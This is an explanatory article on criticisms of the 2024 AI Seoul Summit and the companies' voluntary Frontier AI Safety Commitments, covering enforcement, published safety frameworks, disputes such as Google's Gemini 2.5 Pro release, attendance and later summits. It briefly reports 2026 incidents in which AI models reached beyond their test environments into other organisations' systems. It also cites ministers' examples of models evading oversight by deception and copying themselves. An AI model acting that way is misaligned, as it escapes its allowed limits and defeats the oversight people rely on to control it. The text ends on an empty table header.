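# Criticisms of the AI Seoul Summit and its voluntary commitments

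## What was agreed in Seoul in May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit was the second in a series of international meetings on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted it jointly on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. Governments agreed on three texts. Separately, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments"), eight voluntary promises about how they would assess and limit severe risks from their own models. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so the models it covers change over time.

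### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments, AI companies, academics and some civil society organisations, a term that covers rights groups, unions and charities, met for the first summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Britain and the United States also announced that they were each creating an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

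According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, participants at the first summit, at Bletchley, thought the technology was changing too fast to wait more than six months before meeting again. They planned further summits every six months, first in South Korea and then in France, though the French summit slipped to February 2025. At Bletchley, the UK government announced the Seoul meeting as a "mini virtual summit", with the next in-person summit to follow in France, and attendance at Seoul was lower than at Bletchley.

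The hosts also broadened the summit's agenda. In *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government listed three priorities: safety, innovation and "inclusivity", by which it meant sharing AI's opportunities and benefits equitably.

On 21 May the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a session of national leaders by video link. A few company representatives joined to report how they had acted on the safety promises they made at Bletchley. The next day Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. It had two sessions, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2024). One covered the work of the safety institutes and the interim edition of an international scientific report on AI risks, which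 governments had commissioned at Bletchley and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. The other, titled "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS.

The South Korean foreign ministry organised a second conference, the AI Global Forum, which ran alongside the ministers' meeting in the same place and with mostly the same people. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, in his *Opening Remarks* (2024), presented it as a "multi-stakeholder platform" for a more inclusive conversation about AI. Fourteen companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the Forum, promising to work with safety institutes and to adopt measures such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The pledge is easy to confuse with the Commitments because eight of the companies that Asia Business Daily named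 in *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* signed both. The criticisms that follow concern the Commitments.

### What the governments signed

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its nine paragraphs mostly state general principles. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", supported the creation and growth of AI safety institutes, and pledged to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of how to govern AI.

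The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) covers the companies' promises in half a sentence. After recognising that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility", the leaders "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". In diplomatic language, "note" is weaker than "welcome", which the leaders use for a different document one paragraph later. The British and South Korean governments secured and announced the Commitments, but the companies made them, and no government is a party to them.

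The leaders welcomed an annex to the Declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, in which the same ten countries and the EU addressed the work of AI safety institutes. The UK government noted in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that by May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting one up, and South Korea and Canada had announced plans for theirs. The signing governments declared a "shared ambition" to link these institutes in a network, which might exchange information about what models can do and where they fail, track harms and safety incidents, and build tests and datasets together. The list of activities begins with the words "may include", so none of them is an obligation.

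Ministers agreed on a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, on 22 May. The EU and 27 countries signed it: the ten countries of the Declaration, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China did not sign, although the UK government confirmed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese officials had taken part in that day's talks in person.

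The ministers went into more detail on safety than the leaders had. In their statement, reproduced in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they accepted that it was their role "to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries. They gave two examples of severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out with companies, academics and civil society the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

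That plan was separate from the companies' parallel promise to set thresholds. Donelan explained at the close of the summit that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. The rest of the Ministerial Statement concerns the other two priorities and covers access to AI resources for small firms and universities, energy-efficient chips, digital education and the participation of developing countries.

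### What the companies promised

The Commitments fit on about two pages. In the central commitment, each company undertook to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A few companies already had one, including OpenAI, which had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. The rest had a little under nine months, until the next summit, the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

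*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which the companies called "outcomes". Five paragraphs fall under the first outcome, that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

In Paragraph I, a company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also consider tests by outsiders, such as independent evaluators or its home government (that of the country where it is headquartered).

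Under paragraph II, each company sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risk, unless the company reduces it, counts as intolerable. The company sets them with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and it should respect any relevant international agreements that government has joined. It must explain how it arrived at the thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. A threshold can be based on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the conditions of use, but it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed it.

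Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable to release a model that could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. That decision sets a threshold (paragraph II), and the company tests each new model against it (paragraph I). Paragraph III requires the company to explain how it will keep the risk below the threshold. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's controls.

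Paragraph IV requires each company to set out a procedure for cases where tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The company may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after its precautions would stay below the threshold. If no precautions can achieve that, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's announcement of the Commitments, Bengio welcomed this promise in particular and added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

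In paragraph V, the companies agree to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, to check whether their precautions remain adequate, and to contribute to emerging standards and science.

The second outcome, accountability, consists only of paragraph VI, which commits each company to follow the first five paragraphs and to give people inside the company the roles, responsibilities and resources to do so. The text contains no penalty for breaking a commitment, and no outside body is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken one.

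The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, but may hold back details if the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh what society gains from publication. Trusted actors, including the companies' home governments, should still receive those details, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining how, "if at all", they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them, so a company that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so.

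In the preamble, the companies also reserve the right to change how they meet the three outcomes as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons for it. They affirm a list of then-current good practices, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights from theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publishing what a model can and cannot do.

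### The signatories and their critics

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The other three were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: participants list* (2024) also includes companies that attended without signing, such as Tencent from China and LG AI Research and SK Telecom from South Korea.

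Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The British government added them to the list on its website, and the news service MLex (2025) reported the new names the same day. There have been twenty signatories since then, three of them Chinese.

The critics wanted different things. South Korean rights and public-interest groups wanted binding law and a say in the discussions, and six of them demanded both on the eve of the summit in Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Trade unions and campaigners elsewhere had already protested that the Bletchley summit excluded workers and others whom AI affects directly, as Computer Weekly recalled in *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive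 AI*. Among people who worry chiefly about catastrophic risk, some wanted the summits to focus only on safety. Others approved of the commitments but wanted far more attention to whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this second view.

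## Whether promises without penalties are kept

The Commitments include no penalty for breaking them and no outside check, and each company judges for itself how much risk remains after its precautions. Critics worry that companies will keep such promises while it is easy but break them when keeping them would hurt their business, for instance when a finished model turns out to be dangerous and a competitor is about to release its own.

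*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how voluntary pledges in general can fail. A company can claim to take part but change nothing, carry out only some of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Meanwhile, the pledge can give the public the illusion that the company is doing a great deal.

Suppose testing shows that the newest model from the company in the earlier example may give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, which is the company's threshold. The company's staff decide whether the model has reached the threshold. They add precautions and then decide whether these bring the risk back below it. If they conclude that they do, the company can release the model. Independent evaluators or the company's home government may also have tested the model, but only where the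 company thought that appropriate. An employee, a rival or a minister who disagrees can object publicly, but the Commitments give none of them the power to delay the release.

An outsider would also struggle to prove that a company had broken its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the documents that twelve developers published after the summit and found their promises so vague that it was hard to tell whether the developers had kept them.

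### The testing access agreed at Bletchley

When the companies signed in Seoul, critics already had a precedent for doubting voluntary promises. At Bletchley in November 2023, Sunak had announced that governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI safety institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, identified the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only London-based Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release.

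*Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treated the episode as evidence that voluntary agreements were weakening. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the company's position, telling Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

How serious a breach this was depends on what the companies had promised, and neither they nor the British government published the terms. The Seoul text is at least public. But it is weaker than Sunak's announcement on government testing, because companies agreed to consider outside tests only "as appropriate".

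### What supporters replied

Computer Weekly asked the UK government in May 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over testing, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson for the technology department called the Commitments "a historic first" and said they set a precedent for global standards, because they included companies from the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China. The spokesperson gave no date for mandatory rules.

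That reply is about the breadth of the agreement and does not answer the criticism about enforcement. Breadth still matters, because no single legislature governs all sixteen companies. Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary pledges but accept that such pledges can align practice across legal systems and let companies try different methods.

Bengio gave the Commitments a more qualified welcome. He called them "an important step forward in establishing an international governance regime", but he expected regulation to follow. On this view, the lack of penalties is a real but temporary weakness, so it matters whether legislators act.

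Public embarrassment may also partly substitute for a penalty. Journalists and watchdogs can measure a company against a published promise, and a company that cares what its customers, recruits and regulators think has reason to avoid a bad report. If so, most signatories should have published a framework by the deadline, and those that missed it should have published one after critics named them.

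### Who published a safety framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published grades for the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The grades are one organisation's judgements about quality as well as punctuality. The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, nonetheless called the Commitments "an extraordinary step forward".

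A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework at all. Twelve of the twenty signatories had, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies how to evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

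METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories, which weakens the British claim to have set a global precedent. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

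The growth in the number of safety policies is still some evidence that the commitments had an effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the number rose to twelve in about sixteen months. But some of the later companies might have written one anyway, and the summit did not prompt the earliest policies, which Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2023.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how slowly public pressure can work. It met the February 2025 deadline with an eight-page draft, which applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. The draft also failed to explain how xAI would choose and apply precautions, which is one of the things the Commitments require. xAI promised a revised version within three months. On 13 May, three days after that date had passed in silence,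 The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline. xAI did publish a finished Risk Management Framework later that year, and METR included it in the December count.

xAI caught up late, after the watchdog The Midas Project had named it twice. Mistral AI, which the group also named in February, still had no framework in December. The effect of embarrassment seems to vary by company, and Musk's may be unusually exposed because journalists watch it closely.

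### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check, but it is harder to establish whether a company acts on it. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented attempt to do so.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. A short card followed 22 days later, and on 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version with results from specific safety tests, according to TIME. Google concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

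Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said in early April that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish the card once the model was no longer experimental. But Google had made the model available to all its free users days earlier.

On 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 names, including peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and cited paragraph VIII, under which a company explains how, if at all, it involves governments and other outsiders in assessing risk. They argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use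 it, whatever its maker calls the release. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Google denied any breach. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as outside testers. It acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its release.

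The parliamentarians' strongest complaint concerned paragraph VIII, which commits companies to saying publicly whether a government has tested a model. Google broke that promise by not saying so for five months. The complaint about lateness is weaker, because the Commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Even testing by the UK institute only after release is hard to call a breach, given the words "as appropriate".

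The British government, which had secured the Commitments, could have settled the argument. In July 2025, before the letter, a member of parliament asked it to assess Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied in the case of the model.

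Other signatories faced similar disputes that year. Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This shows that a company can also decide which of its models the promises cover. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

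Two companies have meanwhile changed their decisions on whether to give the UK institute access to unreleased models. Google DeepMind, the only developer to give access before release in 2024, withheld it until after release in 2025. Anthropic, one of the three that had not given access, gave the institute its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept the model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. No other government body outside the United States received it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Sunak, who had said in Seoul that the Commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", told the same newspaper in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

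### The promise to halt

The most demanding promise in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no precautions can keep its risk below the threshold. METR recorded which of the published frameworks set conditions for halting development and which set conditions for halting deployment. Combining its lists gives this picture of the twenty signatories in December 2025:

| Conditions for halting in the company's framework | Signatories |
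|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Six of the twenty companies had written both parts of the promise into their own rules. Although they are a minority, they matter because they include most of the leading American developers.

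The conditions also vary in strength. When Google updated its framework in February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Seoul promise contains neither exception. Google's reasoning has some merit, since one company's restraint does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, but it lets each company wait for the others.

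OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and kept both conditions, but at different levels of danger. Under the second version, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. The framework also requires those safeguards during development, but only at the more severe "Critical" level.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. METR's comparison table used version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*, so the table predates five revisions. The Commitments permit such changes as long as the company publishes them with its reasons, so a signatory could soften its promise to halt without breaking the agreement.

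Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos from the public is the kind of restraint the promise describes. It shows that a company can hold back a valuable model without being legally required to. It is unclear whether the Seoul commitments influenced the decision, because Anthropic already had its own policy before the summit.

### How the White House pledges fared

Starting in July 2023, the Biden administration obtained an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, covering areas such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Sixteen companies eventually signed, and ten of them also signed the Seoul Commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

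The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. The researchers concede this and note that companies have security reasons for not describing how they guard their model weights. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of negligence, but it better supports their main complaint, that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the pledges or informing the public about them. The Seoul commitments include public reporting, but they also assign nobody to monitor compliance.

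The results also resemble the METR count in which companies did well. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. All six had published a framework by December 2025. Voluntary pledges seem to work best on large companies that were already investing in safety, which falls short of what a regulator would want. To tell whether a pledge changes anything, Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report within six months what it did to meet each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway.

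### From pledges to law

Bengio expected regulation to follow, and in some places it has. METR's 2025 comparison sets passages from two newer texts beside the companies' frameworks, which they closely resemble. The California law SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The requirement to comply addresses much of the enforcement criticism, because a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law.

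The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accompanies a binding law, the EU AI Act, though the code's commitments apply to companies that sign it. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That is stricter than the Seoul request for thresholds that "should be possible to assess". In both California and the EU, developers still define their own thresholds.

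The Commitments helped spread the use of company frameworks, which lawmakers then made compulsory, and this is roughly what Bengio had hoped for. But the first frameworks came before the summit, so it would be too generous to credit Seoul with these laws.

Britain has been slower to regulate. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME reported that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI as it sought to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

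On 29 September 2026, six signatories of the Seoul Commitments (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. All three companies had published safety frameworks by then.

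*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external auditor assess them too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The external auditor is an advance on Seoul, where outside scrutiny was optional. The accord creates no legal requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

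Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw it as a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact*).

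The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, after a meeting with a White House task force in early December, the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

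## Whether the summit lost standing and its focus on safety

Before any company had signed the Commitments in Seoul, commentators were calling the summit a step down from Bletchley. Some complained that too few important people were coming, others that the hosts had added so many subjects that safety would get too little attention. Both complaints matter for the Commitments because the text contains no penalties, so companies feel pressure to keep their word only while governments and the press are paying attention.

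### Who came and who stayed away

In late April 2024, Reuters reported that several key Bletchley attendees had turned down invitations to Seoul (*Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd*, Daily Sabah, 2024). The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend. The EU confirmed that its three chief technology regulators, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Vera Jourova, would stay away. Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google researcher known for his warnings about AI, declined because an injury made it hard for him to fly.

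Three weeks later, before the summit opened, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker took the shorter guest list as a sign that a united safety movement had "died before it even got started", in Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead*. Igor Szpotakowski, who researches AI law at Newcastle University, told the magazine that Britain and South Korea lacked the influence to attract other leaders. He expected "no major announcements from political leaders or companies", but the sixteen companies' commitments proved that prediction wrong almost at once. Semafor also reported that the summit's size showed diminishing interest in safety, but it relied on Stokel-Walker's article and so adds no independent evidence.

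The forecast that Canada and the Netherlands would not attend was half right. Both signed the Ministerial Statement, but countries could sign without attending. The UK government's list of participants includes Canada but not the Netherlands, as does the list for the ministers' meeting in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, also joined the leaders' session, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. Eight of the 27 countries that signed the statement are missing from the UK list.

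Attendance fell between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Including the hosts, 28 governments went to Bletchley and 20 took part in Seoul, none of them new. The drop was much steeper outside government. The British list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies, while the Seoul list names nine and 18 respectively.

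Seniority is harder to compare. The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, so heads of government had not lost interest altogether. But The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* lists the leaders' session as a scheduled 90-minute video call, which requires much less of a prime minister than a trip to Korea. Some countries sent deputies to the ministers' meeting the next day. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who held side talks with a German state secretary.

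### The "mini summit" reply

Supporters could answer that nobody had meant Seoul to match Bletchley. Reuters noted that the hosts had always billed it as a "mini summit", and the British government had used the phrase at Bletchley, months before anyone declined an invitation to Seoul. Some absentees were focusing on the later summit in Paris. Linda Griffin, who led public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it was concentrating on that summit and that "nothing will ever live up to a first gathering of its kind".

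This explains most of the fall in numbers, but it doesn't entirely excuse the hosts. They chose the small format, and Reuters reported that organisers had been promoting an event comparable to Bletchley.

CSIS accepted that attendance was down and news coverage "a bit lower", but was not surprised by either, since Seoul was a mini summit. It judged the summit by its results, chiefly the growing number of AI safety institutes and the plan to link them. It thought Bletchley had established the idea of such an institute and Seoul had expanded it internationally.

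That judgement has held up fairly well, since the thinly attended summit helped to create a network that has outlasted a change of American president. The network formed with nine countries and the European AI Office as members, according to Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the University of Oxford. The Trump administration later removed "safety" from the American institute's name, but the institute was still convening the network in March 2026, as the Washington think tank Brookings reported in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

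### The wider agenda

The complaint that the summit lost its focus on safety has a stronger basis. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. The Seoul meeting dropped "Safety" from its title and made safety one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. He told the Guardian at the summit that large technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, to delay regulation. He compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign, according to the institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. He argued that governments could deal with both present harms and the escalating risks.

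Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned against a "kitchen-sink approach", in which the agenda covers everything. The ministers met for three hours and twenty minutes, and one of their two sessions went to energy, jobs, misinformation and bias. Whatever their merits, those subjects took up time that the ministers could have spent on dangerous models.

Tegmark's explanation is harder to support. Companies had an interest in talking about innovation, but people with no such interest also wanted a broader discussion. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Reuters that the policy debate had grown to include "market concentration and environmental impacts", which the largest AI companies have little reason to promote. Tegmark's colleague Imane Bello, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summits, thought the Seoul summit was a success.

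In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024), one of the hosts, put safety first and welcomed the British and American institutes. He then argued that innovation would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change, and that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. He listed a deepening digital divide among AI's dangers, along with fake news made with deepfakes. By that reasoning, inclusivity is partly a safety concern, because lacking AI can harm a country, as can its misuse.

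Donelan defended the agenda by saying that inclusivity covers all risks. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which she and her fellow ministers agreed on, only partly supports this. The ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but under the heading of safety. Their paragraphs on inclusivity are mostly about sharing benefits, education and help for developing countries.

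Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and a Singaporean minister objected to the focus on frontier models, arguing that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the models. The same model can help a doctor write up her notes and a fraudster write emails, and a law against fraud applies to the fraudster without restricting the doctor. If they are right, a summit devoted to the most capable models has the wrong subject, and widening the agenda improved it.

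This works well for harms that somebody chooses to cause and that the law can punish afterwards. It works less well for the severe risks the ministers described. One was a model that evades human oversight or copies itself without permission, which can happen without anyone choosing a harmful use. And punishing someone for using a biological weapon comes too late to prevent the harm. Singapore signed both the Declaration and the Ministerial Statement, so its government evidently saw some place for scrutiny of models.

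Six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs in the body of the Ministerial Statement concern safety, compared with four on innovation and three on inclusivity, the two new themes. The safety paragraphs are also the most specific. CSIS thought the criticism had "some merit", because a focus on safety was what had set Bletchley apart from the many other international meetings on AI. That assessment seems fair, since the hosts made the series less distinctive but still secured the Commitments, the network of institutes and a plan to agree on thresholds for severe risks.

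### Paris and New Delhi

The focus on safety shrank much further at the next two summits. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investment, announcing €109 billion. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

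The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada deals with safety in one short paragraph. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention thresholds for severe risks, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit. CSIS noted that none of the companies that had met the Paris deadline for safety frameworks presented its framework at the event; they showed off new products instead.

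Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that Tegmark called the Paris declaration a step backwards. Dario Amodei, in a statement published by Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted AI's risks to be central to the next one. People whose concerns the broader agenda was supposed to include were unhappy too. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London told Davies that the text did not adequately address real-world harms, and that the summit could have said more about fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries.

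India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was larger again. Brookings put attendance at 300,000 and called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The organisers set up seven working groups, including one on "safe and trusted" AI. In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, answered a question about the lack of focus by saying that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive". He said that safety was still "on the table" but that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park", and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". That was a weak reason for giving safety less time, since the point of the earlier summits was to act before the worst happened. It looked weaker still by September, after models from three companies had reached beyond their test environments.

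The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the word "safety". The signatories wrote of "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and took note of a series of voluntary initiatives.

| Summit and text | Signatories | China signed | US signed | UK signed | Place of safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
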